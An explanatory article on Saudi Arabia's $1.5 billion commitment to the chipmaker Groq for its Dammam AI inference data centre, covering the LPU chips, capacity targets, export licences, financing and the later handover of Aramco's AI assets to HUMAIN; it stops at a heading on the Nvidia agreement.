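# Saudi Arabia's $1.5 billion commitment to Groq and the Dammam data centre

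## The Dammam data centre before the commitment

The Dammam data centre is a computing site on Saudi Arabia's Gulf coast where the American chip company Groq began running AI models for customers in February 2025. Groq built the computing cluster there with Aramco Digital, the technology subsidiary of the state oil company Saudi Aramco. When it opened the site to customers, Groq announced that the kingdom had committed $1.5 billion to expand it. In May 2025 Saudi Arabia launched a state AI company, HUMAIN, which took over the Saudi side of the work from Aramco Digital. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder and much of its staff.

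Jonathan Ross, who had helped lead the development of Google's in-house AI chip, co-founded Groq in 2016. The company was still small when it sought business in the Gulf. Fortune (2024) reported that in August 2024 it had 200 employees and about 300,000 developers on its cloud service, nearly all of them using it for free. Ross told the magazine that Groq had opened paid access to only "little over 30 customers" because it lacked capacity. Investors had just put in $640 million at a valuation of $2.8 billion. Aramco Digital was a new unit set up to bring AI into Aramco's energy business and to help other firms use it.

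### Inference and the LPU

A company trains an AI model once, at great expense, and then runs it repeatedly to answer requests. Running the model is called inference. A language model writes its answer one token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) at a time, so operators measure inference capacity in tokens per second. To produce each token, the hardware has to read the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training, from memory. The speed of this reading largely determines how fast text appears on the user's screen.

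Most inference runs on Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs, which keep the parameters in large but comparatively slow memory chips next to the processor. Groq's Language Processing Unit, or LPU, keeps them in memory on the processor itself. In its product sheet, Groq (2024) lists 230 megabytes of on-chip memory that can be read at up to 80 terabytes per second. That is roughly ten times faster than the memory beside a recent GPU. Groq's software also fixes the timing of every operation in advance, which lets many LPUs work in step without network switches between them.

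The drawback is the 230 megabytes. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each:

70 billion parameters × 1 byte = 70,000 megabytes

70,000 megabytes ÷ 230 megabytes per chip ≈ 304.3 chips

So holding the model takes 305 LPUs at one byte per parameter, or 609 at two. A working system needs more memory, because the chips must also store a running record of each user's conversation. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, puts the requirement for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models at about 576 LPUs in nine racks. Those chips hold about 132 gigabytes, so at one byte per parameter the model fills a little over half their memory. The system gives each user around 300 tokens per second, about ten times the rate of Nvidia's H100.

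*SHIP* (2026), by Bitar, Vellora Vayalapra and colleagues at Groq, describes how the company's cloud ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on 72 servers of eight LPUs each, again 576 chips. The engineers split each layer of a model among a group of neighbouring chips, and each group passes its results to the next. Some models took thousands of chips.

Buyers therefore need LPUs in large numbers. The 19,000 that Groq put in Dammam have about 4.4 terabytes of on-chip memory in total, less than a single large hard drive, and could hold about 33 copies of a model that needs 576 chips. Bitar and colleagues give the power provision as 388 watts per LPU, including its share of the server, or about 7.4 megawatts for 19,000 chips before cooling.

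### From memorandum to running cluster

The project first became public in March 2024 at LEAP, Riyadh's annual technology conference. The Arab News article *Aramco's tech arm takes the lead as global giants sign deals* (2024) described it as a "potential partnership". Groq's later timeline lists the event as the signing of a memorandum of understanding, normally a statement of intent. Tareq Amin, then chief executive of Aramco Digital, spoke of a dream of building the world's largest AI infrastructure service in Saudi Arabia.

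Six months later, at the Global AI Summit in Riyadh in September 2024, Aramco Digital and Groq (2024) announced a partnership to build what they called the world's largest inferencing data centre. Aramco Digital would sell its capacity through an online marketplace named nawat. In an interview for Bloomberg's *Chip Startup Groq Backs Saudi AI Ambitions With Aramco Deal* (2024), Ross said that the centre would be running by the end of the year, starting with 19,000 LPUs, and could later grow to 200,000. Aramco Digital remained open to other suppliers. Data Center Dynamics's *Aramco Digital announces partnerships to boost AI and wireless technologies* listed, among the company's other agreements at the time, a memorandum with Cerebras, an American rival of Groq that also sells fast inference.

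Groq also needed US government approval, since LPUs fall under US export controls. Ross told Bloomberg that Groq had been "very open with Commerce" about its plans and expected no obstacle. The company told Reuters that by February 2025 it had the licences it needed to ship to Dammam (Sophia and Nellis, 2025, *AI chip startup Groq secures $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia*).

The hardware shipped in the second half of December 2024. Middle East AI News, in *Groq LPUs ship to Saudi to build world's largest AI infrastructure cluster*, reported that the shipment contained hundreds of racks and that the launch had been delayed beyond the end of the year. That quantity is roughly consistent with 19,000 chips, which would fill about 297 racks at 64 LPUs each, the usual description of Groq's product, or about 264 at 72 each, the layout that Bitar and colleagues describe.

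Groq has given two figures for how long the installation took. In its announcement of 10 February 2025, Groq (2025) wrote that it had built the cluster in December and brought it online "in just eight days". Ross gave 51 days in a LinkedIn post quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Groq secures $1.5bn from Saudi Arabia to expand AI inference infrastructure* (2025). Both could be true if they measure different things. Counting 51 days back from the February announcement gives 21 December, in the same fortnight as the shipment, so Ross may have meant the time from delivery to public opening. Groq's eight days may cover only the time to get a first set of racks running. This is a guess based on the calendar, since Ross gave no starting date.

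At LEAP in February 2025, Ross announced that GroqCloud, Groq's service for renting out inference over the internet, was live in Dammam on 19,000 LPUs. Middle East AI News' *Groq opens EMEA's largest AI compute centre in Saudi Arabia* (2025) described the site as the second GroqCloud region anywhere. Ross and officials from the Saudi side ran several models on it from the stage, including Allam, an Arabic and English language model that the Saudi government developed. Customers could choose to run their work at the site.

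Claims about the centre's size at its opening warrant some caution. Ross gave the figure of 19,000 chips as a plan in September and as a fact in February, but Groq's written announcement gives no chip count. The 2024 plan was for the "world's largest" centre, whereas Groq described the one that opened as the region's largest inference cluster.

### The 2024 targets

In 2024, Aramco Digital and Groq gave several capacity figures for the project, in different units and with different dates. Saudi Gazette's *Aramco Digital, Groq Partner to build world's largest AI Inferencing Data Center* (2024) has the most precise figures, 5.28 million tokens per second by the end of 2024 and 53 million "by 2025", which presumably means during that year.

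If 19,000 LPUs were to deliver the first of those figures, each chip would account for

5,280,000 ÷ 19,000 ≈ 278 tokens per second

and the 2025 target would need

53,000,000 ÷ 278 ≈ 190,000 chips

That is close to the 200,000 LPUs that Ross mentioned to Bloomberg, so the token targets and the chip counts very likely come from the same plan. But Ross gave no date, saying only that the centre "could later expand" to 200,000. Reaching the 53 million figure would have required completing nearly all of that expansion by the end of 2025 and raising the power supply from about 7 megawatts to about 74.

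The figure of 278 tokens per second per LPU is a planning average, and users don't see that speed. One LPU alone cannot run a large model. At this rate, a group of 576 would produce about 160,000 tokens per second, enough for about 530 people at once if each receives 300 per second. Actual output depends on the model, the length of the conversations and the share of work spent reading prompts. Neither company specified whether its targets included tokens in users' questions as well as in the answers.

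Two other targets also circulated, 25 million and 1 billion tokens per second:

| Capacity target | Due | LPUs needed at 278 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5.28 million tokens per second | End of 2024 | 19,000 |
| 25 million | End of March 2025 | About 90,000 |
| 53 million | 2025 | About 190,000 |
| 1 billion | No date | About 3.6 million |

Middle East AI News treated the 25 million figure as the capacity of the Saudi centre, but Benzinga's *Groq To Deploy AI In Saudi Arabia With Aramco* reported it as a goal for Groq as a whole. Benzinga's account seems more likely, because Groq planned to serve 20% to 40% of its on-demand traffic from Saudi Arabia, and 5.28 million is 21% of 25 million. A site with 19,000 chips in February could also hardly have reached 90,000 by the end of March. The one billion figure was Ross's long-term ambition for the kingdom, and at the 2024 rate per chip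 it would take almost 190 times the hardware of the first cluster.

The joint press release of September 2024 is harder to reconcile with the newspaper's figures. The companies promised "billions of tokens per day" by the end of 2024 and hundreds of billions per day by 2025. But 5.28 million tokens per second, sustained all day, is about 456 billion per day, and 53 million is about 4.6 trillion. Most likely, the per-second figures describe the hardware's maximum capacity and the daily ones describe the traffic the partners expected. Bitar and colleagues put the traffic of Groq's entire public cloud at hundreds of billions of tokens a day, which fits that reading. Checking whether the project met its 2025 target therefore requires choosing between two thresholds that differ by a factor of at least five, and probably more.

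### What each side wanted

Saudi Arabia's stated motive was to earn money from something other than oil. Ross told Bloomberg that Aramco was planning "massive capital deployments" in AI computing for that purpose, and the September release tied the centre to Vision 2030, the kingdom's programme for diversifying its economy. Mark Heaps, Groq's chief technology evangelist, made the same case to Data Center Dynamics in November 2024, saying that the country has abundant cheap electricity and that computing is a way to sell it. Aramco Digital also had its own model to run, a voice assistant named Norous.

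American export restrictions had also limited how many of Nvidia's newest chips the kingdom could buy. Groq offered a different chip, the LPU, and expected to get permission to ship it. The LPU was only a partial substitute because the Dammam cluster does inference but not training.

A centre on Saudi soil also lets the government and local companies use AI without sending their data abroad. This is a sensible reason to want one, particularly for a state that has built its own language model, but the partners did not give it in their September release. Amin's phrase "the localization of advanced technologies" came closest. Groq sells the Dammam capacity to customers worldwide, so keeping Saudi data at home can only have been part of the purpose.

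Groq's interest is easier to explain, because it had far more users than it could serve and very few of them paid. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates Groq's 2024 revenue at $90 million. Ross put the cost of the first Saudi cluster "in the order of nine figures", meaning at least $100 million, so one partner was ready to spend more on a single site than Groq's estimated revenue for the year. Saudi Arabia also offered cheap power and available land, and Ross pointed out that a signal from there reaches four billion people within 100 milliseconds, which matters to a company that competes on speed. Groq set up a regional headquarters in Riyadh, and Ross expected to work with Aramco Digital on "quite a bit of our deployment in this region".

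### Who paid, and who owns the chips

Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Aramco would pay for the first cluster and Groq would run it. Heaps later described Aramco Digital and Saudi Arabia as funding the project, and Middle East AI News credited Aramco's financial backing at the opening. The same article described the $1.5 billion as joint Aramco and Groq money, so Groq may have contributed something. The exact sum is not public, but nine figures means between $100 million and just under $1 billion, or roughly $5,300 to $53,000 for each of the 19,000 LPUs, including everything around them. That range is too wide to show whether Aramco paid a high or low price.

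Ownership of the hardware is not public either. Some evidence suggests that Groq sold it. SiliconANGLE's *AI model-optimized chip developer Groq receives $1.5B commitment from Saudi Arabia* (2025) describes Groq selling its racks outright, and Middle East AI News reports that the December shipment went to Aramco Digital and that Amin confirmed its arrival. But Groq markets Dammam as a region of its own cloud and sells the capacity under its own name. That would fit either Groq keeping the hardware while Aramco paid in advance for a share of the output, or Groq operating Aramco's machines for a fee. The owner bears the loss as the chips age and has the stronger claim to decide what replaces them.

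## What Saudi Arabia committed in February 2025

The Saudi government presented the $1.5 billion for Groq as part of a larger package. Argaam's *LEAP 2025 secures $14.9B in deals on opening day* (2025), dated 9 February, put the total at more than $14.9 billion, so Groq's share was about a tenth. Groq issued a press release the next day. No contract is public, so the only sources are the parties' statements and press reports, which disagree even about who was paying.

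### The terms Groq announced

In *Saudi Arabia Announces $1.5 Billion Expansion to Fuel AI-powered Economy* (2025), Groq wrote that it had "secured a $1.5 billion commitment from the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia" for "expanded delivery" of its inference infrastructure, meaning more LPU systems. Groq did not name the ministry, fund or company that would pay. It gave no schedule, chip count or power capacity, and it mentioned no conditions.

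Groq called the deal an agreement, and Ross said in a 2025 interview, Masters of Scale's *With Groq, Jonathan Ross is taking AI inference to new speeds*, that the company had signed it. Payments under a signed agreement might still depend, for example, on Groq delivering chips by certain dates or on a Saudi partner having a building ready. Groq did not claim to be the only supplier. Alan Chabra, an executive at its rival Cerebras, said in Computer Weekly's *Saudi Arabia to be global kingpin of AI grunt work* that Aramco also planned to expand its deal with Cerebras.

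Sophia and Nellis of Reuters first noted that the commitment lacked details of timing and location. In a fuller version, after Groq had responded to Reuters, they reported that the company would receive funds during 2025 and use them to expand the existing Dammam data centre. They did not specify whether the whole $1.5 billion would arrive that year. If it did, Groq would receive an average of about $140 million a month from the announcement to the end of December, which is more than Sacra's estimate of its revenue for all of 2024.

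### Who was paying

The Saudi communications ministry (MCIT) described the deal differently, writing in *Saudi Arabia Solidifies Its Position as a Regional and Global Hub* (2025) that Groq and Aramco Digital jointly "announced a $1.5 billion investment" in AI cloud computing. This wording leaves open whether Groq was also putting in money. Many of the other entries on the ministry's list are pledges by foreign companies to spend their own money in the kingdom, including $500 million from Salesforce, $300 million from Databricks and $150 million from Tencent Cloud.

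That list makes it easy to mistake Groq for another foreign investor, and Telecom Review's *Saudi Arabia Attracts USD 14.9 Billion in Tech Investments* (2025) reported that Groq had pledged the $1.5 billion itself. This is almost certainly wrong, since the sum was more than twice what Groq had raised in its latest funding round. *LEAP 2025 opens to record breaking $14.9bn USD of tech investment announcements* (2025), published by Informa, which helps organise the conference, called the deal a "partnership" between Groq and Aramco Digital without saying who had pledged the money. Computer Weekly attributed the pledge to Aramco.

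Most of these versions can be reconciled. The Saudi state owns most of Aramco, which owns Aramco Digital, so a payment from either company could loosely count as a commitment from the kingdom. Aramco Digital was already Groq's partner at Dammam, so it or its parent was the most likely payer as of February 2025. But Groq named only the kingdom, and its wording would also fit a payment from any other state body.

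It is less clear how much Groq had paid. Ian Andrew, the company's chief revenue officer, told Computer Weekly that the $1.5 billion came on top of money Groq had already spent building the first cluster in late 2024. He would not give the total. Yet The Star's *Chip startup Groq backs Saudi AI ambitions* (2024) reported that Aramco was supposed to fund that cluster. Perhaps Groq paid to manufacture the chips and Aramco reimbursed it, or each covered a share. Andrew's statement indicates that the $1.5 billion was new money and did not include the cost of the 19,000 chips already running.

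### Shares, equipment or a data centre

Some of the trade press treated the commitment as fundraising. Clarke (2025), in *Groq raises US$1.5 billion as Saudi Arabia invests in AI*, suggested that Groq could use some of the money to redesign its chip for a more advanced manufacturing process. Data Center Dynamics called the deal an investment and a "funding agreement". Technology companies usually raise money by selling shares, which would have been a very different transaction from the one Groq announced.

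Had Saudi Arabia bought shares, it would own part of Groq, and Groq could spend the cash on anything, including new chip designs. The stake would have been large. At the $2.8 billion valuation of August 2024, new shares worth $1.5 billion would amount to

1.5 ÷ (2.8 + 1.5) ≈ 35% of the company.

If Saudi Arabia had bought equipment, it would own racks of LPUs, and Groq would record revenue as it delivered them. Groq could spend only the profit from those sales on other things, such as chip design. Paying for a data centre would also mean covering some mix of buildings, power supply, cooling and operating costs, and much of the money might pass through Groq to contractors or never reach Groq at all.

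The evidence against a share purchase is strong. In July 2025, *Nvidia Challenger Groq Discusses $6 Billion Valuation* (Mascarenhas and Weinberg) reported that Groq was discussing a new funding round, and still compared the proposed price with the $2.8 billion valuation. A Saudi purchase of $1.5 billion in new shares would have raised that valuation to $4.3 billion even if the share price had not risen. When Groq (2025) announced a $750 million round that September, it named Disruptive, BlackRock and Deutsche Telekom Capital Partners among the investors, and Samsung and Cisco among those continuing their support, but no Saudi body. Such lists are often incomplete, but it would be odd to leave out the owner of about a third of the company.

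It is harder to tell whether the commitment was an equipment purchase or payment for a data centre. The best guide is the first cluster, where Aramco paid and Groq ran the site. Shortly before LEAP, Middle East AI News reported that Aramco Digital would also "provide the investment required" to reach the partners' long-term capacity goal. Ross told Masters of Scale that "the way that we deploy around the world is we partner up". He explained that Groq had originally meant to sell hardware and use the proceeds to build its own cloud, but potential customers already had working systems and saw a new chip as extra trouble. A partner that pays for the hardware and lets Groq run it gets around both Groq's lack of capital and customers' reluctance to adopt a new chip.

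Saudi Arabia therefore most likely agreed to pay for more of what it already had at Dammam, with Groq supplying and operating the LPU systems. Groq told Reuters that it would receive the funds itself, so a large part was probably for its hardware and services. The share for buildings and power is unknown.

The expansion also seems to have had its own agreement. In the same interview, Ross described signing a contract for the first cluster, having almost 20,000 chips in service 51 days later, and then signing a separate deal to expand it. The 51 days therefore ran from the signing of the first contract, not from the arrival of the hardware.

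### The export licences

Groq had obtained its export licences for Dammam from the US Commerce Department. The department requires licences for exports of powerful AI chips to Saudi Arabia, largely because it worries that the chips could end up in China.

The LPU comes from an older manufacturing process than Nvidia's recent chips, but the rules depend mainly on computing speed. Officials multiply a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each value it works on. A score of 4,800 or more is enough to put a data centre chip under the tightest controls. The LPU can perform 750 trillion operations per second on 8-bit values, which gives

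750 × 8 = 6,000.

According to The Decoder's *Oil giant builds world's largest AI inference center in Saudi Arabia*, Groq had chosen not to sell to Chinese companies, which presumably helped it get the licences. The licences seemed to remove the most obvious political obstacle to the expansion.

An export licence normally covers a stated quantity of goods and a named recipient. Groq did not disclose how many LPUs its licences allowed it to ship, and it mentioned only Dammam. It may have needed further approvals for a much larger expansion or for sites elsewhere in Saudi Arabia, both of which it was soon discussing.

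### More sites and 3.5 million chips

Andrew described the most ambitious version of the plan in an interview with Computer Weekly. He spoke of expanding to "other sites in Saudi over the year", and Aramco was already looking at several locations. The plan Groq had described to Reuters was confined to Dammam. The interview was published in 2025, after LEAP, and probably early in the year, since Andrew referred to expansion "over the year".

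Andrew expected the Saudi sites to form the largest region in Groq's network and to serve customers in Europe, North Africa and West Asia. He also confirmed that keeping Saudi data in the country was a motive for the project. Amrik Sangha, a lawyer who advises technology companies on data centres in the Gulf, was sceptical about the plan to serve customers abroad. He told the magazine that the region was struggling to meet its own growing demand and had no capacity to spare for Europe.

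On the size of the Saudi facility, Andrew said: "It's probably over 3.5 million LPUs" over the course of 2025. He added that this was a rough calculation. It does not fit the budget:

$1.5 billion ÷ 3.5 million LPUs ≈ $430 per LPU

$1.5 billion ÷ 200,000 LPUs = $7,500 per LPU

The second line uses the full size Ross had suggested for Dammam in 2024. Because 19,000 of those chips were already in place, the money would have to buy 181,000 more, at about $8,300 each.

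Groq has not published a bulk price for LPUs, but other figures give a rough guide. The first cluster cost at least $5,300 per chip, including supporting infrastructure. Computer Weekly linked Groq's $640 million funding round to a plan for 100,000 LPUs, which comes to $6,400 each, although the money also had to cover salaries and other costs. The electronics distributor Mouser has listed a single-LPU card at a retail price of $19,948, but a buyer on the Saudi scale would expect to pay far less.

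| Basis for the price | Cost per LPU | LPUs for $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew's estimate | $430 | 3.5 million |
| First Dammam cluster, lowest possible cost | $5,300 | About 285,000 |
| Groq's 2024 funding round and expansion plan | $6,400 | About 234,000 |
| Full Dammam site as suggested in 2024 | $7,500 | 200,000 |
| Single card at retail | $19,948 | About 75,000 |

Ross's figure of 200,000 is well within this range, and Andrew's is more than ten times the highest of the other estimates. At $5,300 each, 3.5 million LPUs would cost about $18.5 billion, more than the combined value of all the deals announced on LEAP's opening day.

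Groq could have made the bare silicon, at least, for under $430 a chip. *Groq Inference Tokenomics* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) estimated that Groq paid less than $6,000 for each wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts chips. An LPU measures about 725 square millimetres, so roughly 70 fit on a standard wafer, at less than $90 each before Groq discards the faulty ones.

But LPUs need a lot of other hardware. Patel and Nishball counted 144 conventional processors and 144 terabytes of ordinary memory in a system of 576 LPUs, or one processor and one terabyte for every four LPUs. At $430 per LPU, about $1,700 would have to pay for four LPUs, their processor and memory, and their share of the racks, cabling, power and cooling, and the terabyte of memory alone could use up most of that.

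Power would have been just as serious a problem. Groq's engineers put the power draw of each LPU at 388 watts, so 3.5 million chips would draw about 1,360 megawatts before cooling. MCIT gave a capacity for only one data centre deal at LEAP, which was up to 300 megawatts for the deal between the investment firm KKR and Gulf Data Hub.

Groq's earlier plans were also much smaller. In *Conversation with Groq CEO Jonathan Ross*, a public interview from spring 2024, Ross set a company-wide goal of 1.5 million LPUs by the end of 2025. Groq's deals at that point, including the one it was preparing with Aramco Digital, covered a little over 10% of that goal. Andrew was now suggesting more than twice Ross's company-wide goal for Saudi Arabia alone, in the same year.

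Andrew's figure may have come from Ross's undated goal of one billion tokens per second, rather than from what $1.5 billion would buy. At the 2024 rate per chip, that goal would require 3.6 million LPUs, which is close to Andrew's figure. He could have converted the goal into chips and then attached it to 2025, but he did not explain his calculation.

Computer Weekly also reported that Aramco and Groq had "quietly dropped" their ambition to build the world's largest AI inference cluster, which fits the more modest wording of Groq's February announcement. Dropping it suggests that the partners did not expect to install 3.5 million chips within the year.

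## Delivery in 2025 and the move from Aramco Digital to HUMAIN

By July 2025, five months after the announcement, Groq was asking investors for money to fill its Saudi orders. Jaiswal (2025), in *AI chip startup Groq discusses $6 billion valuation, The Information reports*, wrote that the company had discussed raising $300 million to $500 million at a valuation of $6 billion, including the new money. Groq probably needed the cash because Saudi Arabia was paying out its $1.5 billion commitment as Groq delivered equipment and services, rather than upfront.

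### Payment on delivery

Neither side has published a payment schedule. The best clue is a Groq spokesperson's statement in The Information's *AI Chipmaker Groq Slashes Projections Soon After Sharing With Investors* (2025) that the company had moved some of its expected revenue to 2026 because it lacked data centre capacity. That shortage would not have delayed a grant or a share purchase, but it would have delayed revenue from equipment sales, because a company normally records revenue only once the customer has received what it is paying for, and a rack of LPUs needs floor space, power and cooling before anyone can use it. It would also have delayed revenue from computing time, which Groq cannot sell until the chips are running. The spokesperson was describing Groq's total revenue, but the Saudi commitment was worth more than 16 times Sacra's estimate of that revenue for 2024, so it must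 have had a large effect on any forecast.

Groq told Reuters in February that it would receive Saudi funds during 2025. Some of those may have been deposits, which buyers of expensive equipment often pay and which the seller cannot count as revenue until it delivers. But if the deposits had covered the full cost of building the racks, Groq would have had little need to raise money for the same purpose.

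A supplier that gets most of its money on delivery has to pay for chips, memory, processors and circuit boards months beforehand. Suppose Groq delivered the whole $1.5 billion evenly over two years, and spent 80 cents to earn each dollar. Its bills would come to

$1.5 billion × 0.8 ÷ 24 months = $50 million a month.

If Groq received the Saudi payment six to ten months after paying its suppliers, it would have to find $300 million to $500 million elsewhere. The 80 cents, the two years and the delay are assumptions chosen to show the mechanism, and the real figures could be quite different. Delivering the same order in one year instead of two would tie up twice as much cash.

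Groq offered shareholders roughly 5% to 8% of the company to raise money, although companies with firm orders can often borrow against them instead. Lenders may not have considered the Saudi contracts firm enough, or Groq may have found it attractive to sell shares at about twice the previous year's valuation.

### The revenue forecasts

According to Jaiswal, Groq had told investors that its Saudi contracts would help it bring in about $500 million in revenue in 2025. Middle East AI News' *Groq seeks $500 million to fulfil Saudi orders* took this to mean $500 million from the Saudi business alone. At the end of July, however, TrendForce's *Groq Cuts 2025 Revenue Projection by USD 1.5B* (2025), citing figures from The Information via Business Korea, put the forecast for the entire company at $500 million, down from $2 billion. The earlier figure was therefore probably also the company-wide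 total, with Saudi Arabia supplying part of it. Groq may already have been showing investors the lower forecast when the first report appeared.

Techzine's *Groq aims to raise $600 million in new investment round* dates the higher forecast of $2 billion to around the time of the Saudi commitment. The forecast was about 22 times Groq's estimated 2024 revenue, and Groq probably counted on receiving most of the Saudi money within 2025 to reach it. Even with the full $1.5 billion, Groq would have needed another $500 million from other customers, more than five times its estimated 2024 revenue.

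The forecast fell by about $1.5 billion, the same amount as the commitment. Groq had apparently not removed the Saudi deal from its plans, since in July it still expected the Saudi contracts to contribute to that year's revenue. The match is probably a coincidence of round numbers, and delays with other customers may explain some of the fall.

The lower forecast limits how much of the commitment Groq could have expected to earn that year. Even if all its revenue had come from Saudi Arabia, that would have been only a third of the $1.5 billion, leaving $1 billion for later years. The share must have been smaller, since Groq had paying customers elsewhere. This limit does not cover any part of the commitment that went to other companies for buildings and power.

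Groq's spokesperson accepted that the company had moved revenue to the following year, but its chief operating officer, according to Techzine, suggested that the figures may have been misunderstood. Both could be right if, for example, someone mistook the value of signed orders for a revenue forecast. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in July that Groq expected to earn the missing revenue in 2026. Gulf News' *Groq, AI chip startup, raises $750 million at $6.9 billion valuation* reported that Ross declined to comment on sales when Groq closed its funding round in September. Groq's 2025 revenue from Saudi Arabia is not public.

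### Chips, cash or space

The spokesperson's explanation, a lack of data centre capacity, is plausible. Groq could install its hardware quickly when it had the space. Middle East AI News reported that the company decided to build its first European data centre, in Helsinki, only four weeks before opening it in July. The first Dammam cluster had taken 51 days from contract to service. But both installations were small or medium-sized. Expanding Dammam to the 200,000 LPUs that Ross had once suggested would require about 70 megawatts of extra power, and a site of that size usually takes a year or more to build.

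If Dammam was short of space, the Saudi side may have caused part of the delay, since a local partner probably would have provided the building and the electricity. But the shortage could also have been elsewhere, since Groq was opening data centres in North America and Europe in the same months and had customers waiting for them.

Money may also have been a constraint. Groq would have had less reason to raise cash to fulfil the contracts if it had already built the Saudi racks and lacked only the space for them, so it probably had not yet made much of the equipment. TrendForce noted that the lower forecast was a setback for Samsung, which was counting on Groq as a customer for its chip factories.

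The funding round grew over the summer. It stood at $300 million to $500 million in early July and later rose to about $600 million, with the investment firm Disruptive reportedly providing more than half. Groq then reopened the round to more investors and finished with $750 million. By then Ross was describing a broader purpose than filling Saudi orders. He told Bloomberg that the money would pay for more data centre capacity, including new locations in 2025 and 2026 and a first site in the Asia-Pacific region.

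Ross also said that customers were asking for more capacity than Groq could supply. The company had expanded by more than 10% in the previous month, and all of the new capacity was already in use. It had 13 facilities in the United States, Canada, Europe and the Middle East, but he would not reveal their total capacity. These figures do not show how much of the growth took place in Saudi Arabia. In late October, Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* still described Dammam as a data centre with 19,000 LPUs, the same number as at its opening. The outlet may have been repeating the old figure, but any expansion up to then had apparently attracted little notice.

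### HUMAIN takes over the relationship

Groq's Saudi partner was changing while Groq was looking for money. In May 2025 the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched HUMAIN, a company meant to invest and operate across the whole AI business, from data centres to finished applications. PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025) came out in the week of President Trump's visit to Saudi Arabia. Semafor's *HUMAIN deploys OpenAI’s new models with Groq* (2025) said the company aimed to consolidate the kingdom's AI bets, previously spread among several state bodies. PIF later moved another of its subsidiaries, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, into HUMAIN.

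HUMAIN's chief executive was Tareq Amin, who had run Aramco Digital when it made its agreement with Groq. His move gave Groq an ally at HUMAIN. It also meant that the person who had arranged the Dammam project now worked for a company owned by PIF, while Aramco Digital, which had paid for the project, belonged to Aramco.

In May, Groq announced that it was "an official inference provider for HUMAIN". The wording did not imply exclusivity, and HUMAIN was also making agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. Groq mentioned the Dammam data centre in the announcement and continued, "It's part of a $1.5 billion commitment from the Kingdom". "It" could refer to the data centre or to the work for HUMAIN. If Groq meant the data centre, the sentence conflicts with Ian Andrew's statement to Computer Weekly that the $1.5 billion came on top of the money already spent there. If Groq meant the work for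 HUMAIN, some of the commitment would go towards serving the new company. Either way, Groq was presenting HUMAIN as a continuation of the Dammam project.

The partnership's first public product came in August. OpenAI released two models that anyone could download and run, and HUMAIN and Groq put both into service in Saudi Arabia within days. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia hosts first regional deployment of OpenAI models through HUMAIN-Groq partnership* (2025) reported HUMAIN's claim of speeds above 500 tokens per second for the larger model, gpt-oss-120B, and above 1,000 for the smaller, gpt-oss-20B. The companies promoted the service to organisations that Saudi law requires to keep their data in the kingdom. They did not disclose the commercial terms or how much use they expected.

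Arab News located the Groq hardware in "HUMAIN's sovereign data centers", but in October Middle East AI News still listed the Groq cluster among Aramco's assets. HUMAIN could have opened a separate site with its own LPUs, but a simpler explanation is that it was using the chips at Dammam, either by renting capacity or by running the service on Aramco's behalf. The original cluster had enough room for this, since one copy of gpt-oss-120B, at 576 LPUs, would have occupied about 3% of it.

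HUMAIN's chatbot would not have needed much more hardware. In September Ross told Bloomberg that Groq powered some of HUMAIN's services, including HUMAIN Chat, which runs on a 34-billion-parameter version of Allam. One copy of that model needs at least 148 LPUs at one byte per parameter. A popular service would need many copies, and nobody has published the number of users. Still, HUMAIN could have launched all of these products without any additional chips from Groq, so they are weak evidence that the expansion was under way.

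On 13 October the communications ministry (MCIT) published a short notice, *Minister of communications Meets with Groq Founder and CEO* (2025), which said that the minister, Abdullah Alswaha, had met Ross to discuss wider cooperation on AI chips and "sustainable computing". The notice gave no sums, sites or delivery dates, and did not mention the February commitment. Later that month HUMAIN named Groq as a partner in HUMAIN One, its new software for automating office work. Relations were clearly still good, but neither announcement committed anyone to buy more LPUs.

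### Aramco's stake in HUMAIN

On 28 October 2025, PIF and Aramco announced a plan to combine their AI efforts. They outlined the main points in a non-binding term sheet, so either side can still abandon the deal (PIF, 2025). Aramco would acquire a "significant minority stake" in HUMAIN, while PIF would keep the majority. Both shareholders would contribute AI assets, capabilities and staff.

The partners did not list the assets. Middle East AI News named Aramco Digital and the Groq cluster as relevant ones, but made clear that its list was unofficial. The choice was sensible, since both were among the best-known parts of Aramco's AI business. The companies still had to sign binding agreements and obtain regulatory approval, and they gave no completion date.

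The deal took just over a year to complete. In March 2026, Aramco was still working on its plans for the stake, according to w.media's *Aramco reports billion dollar gains from AI, digital and technology solutions* (2026). Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reported the completion on 1 November. Aramco took 49% of HUMAIN through a wholly owned subsidiary, and PIF kept 51%. The press release, reproduced in Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026), put Aramco's cash contribution at about $2.6 billion during 2026, "in addition to AI, compute, and digital assets".

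The release does not mention Groq or the Dammam data centre. Aramco's quarterly results mentioned Dammam two days later, but the reference was to the "Dammam development project", which is unrelated to the LPUs and which Xinhua's *Saudi Aramco's adjusted net income up 9 pct in Q3* (2026) lists alongside crude oil and gas projects.

The Groq cluster probably did go to HUMAIN, at least in part. The strongest hint is the word "compute", which was absent from the 2025 description of what Aramco would contribute and suggests computing hardware as well as software and staff. HUMAIN had also been offering services on Groq chips for more than a year. The lack of any mention of the cluster by name is only weak evidence against a transfer, because the cluster was small by HUMAIN's standards. The original 19,000 LPUs draw about a quarter of one percent of the 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity that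 HUMAIN plans by 2030. However, Aramco could have contributed other computers, including the supercomputers it uses to search for oil. And if Groq owned the LPUs, Aramco could have transferred only the building or its rights to use the capacity.

Aramco could transfer the hardware already at Dammam and keep the expansion contract, with its obligation to pay Groq, or it could transfer both. Transferring a contract generally requires the other party's consent, so Aramco would probably have needed Groq's. Unlike the February commitment, the $2.6 billion goes from Aramco to HUMAIN, which can spend it on any supplier's chips, and none of the announcements reserves a share for Groq. If HUMAIN did take over the remaining payments to Groq, Aramco would still bear almost half of the cost through its stake.

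## The Nvidia agreement and its consequences for Dammam

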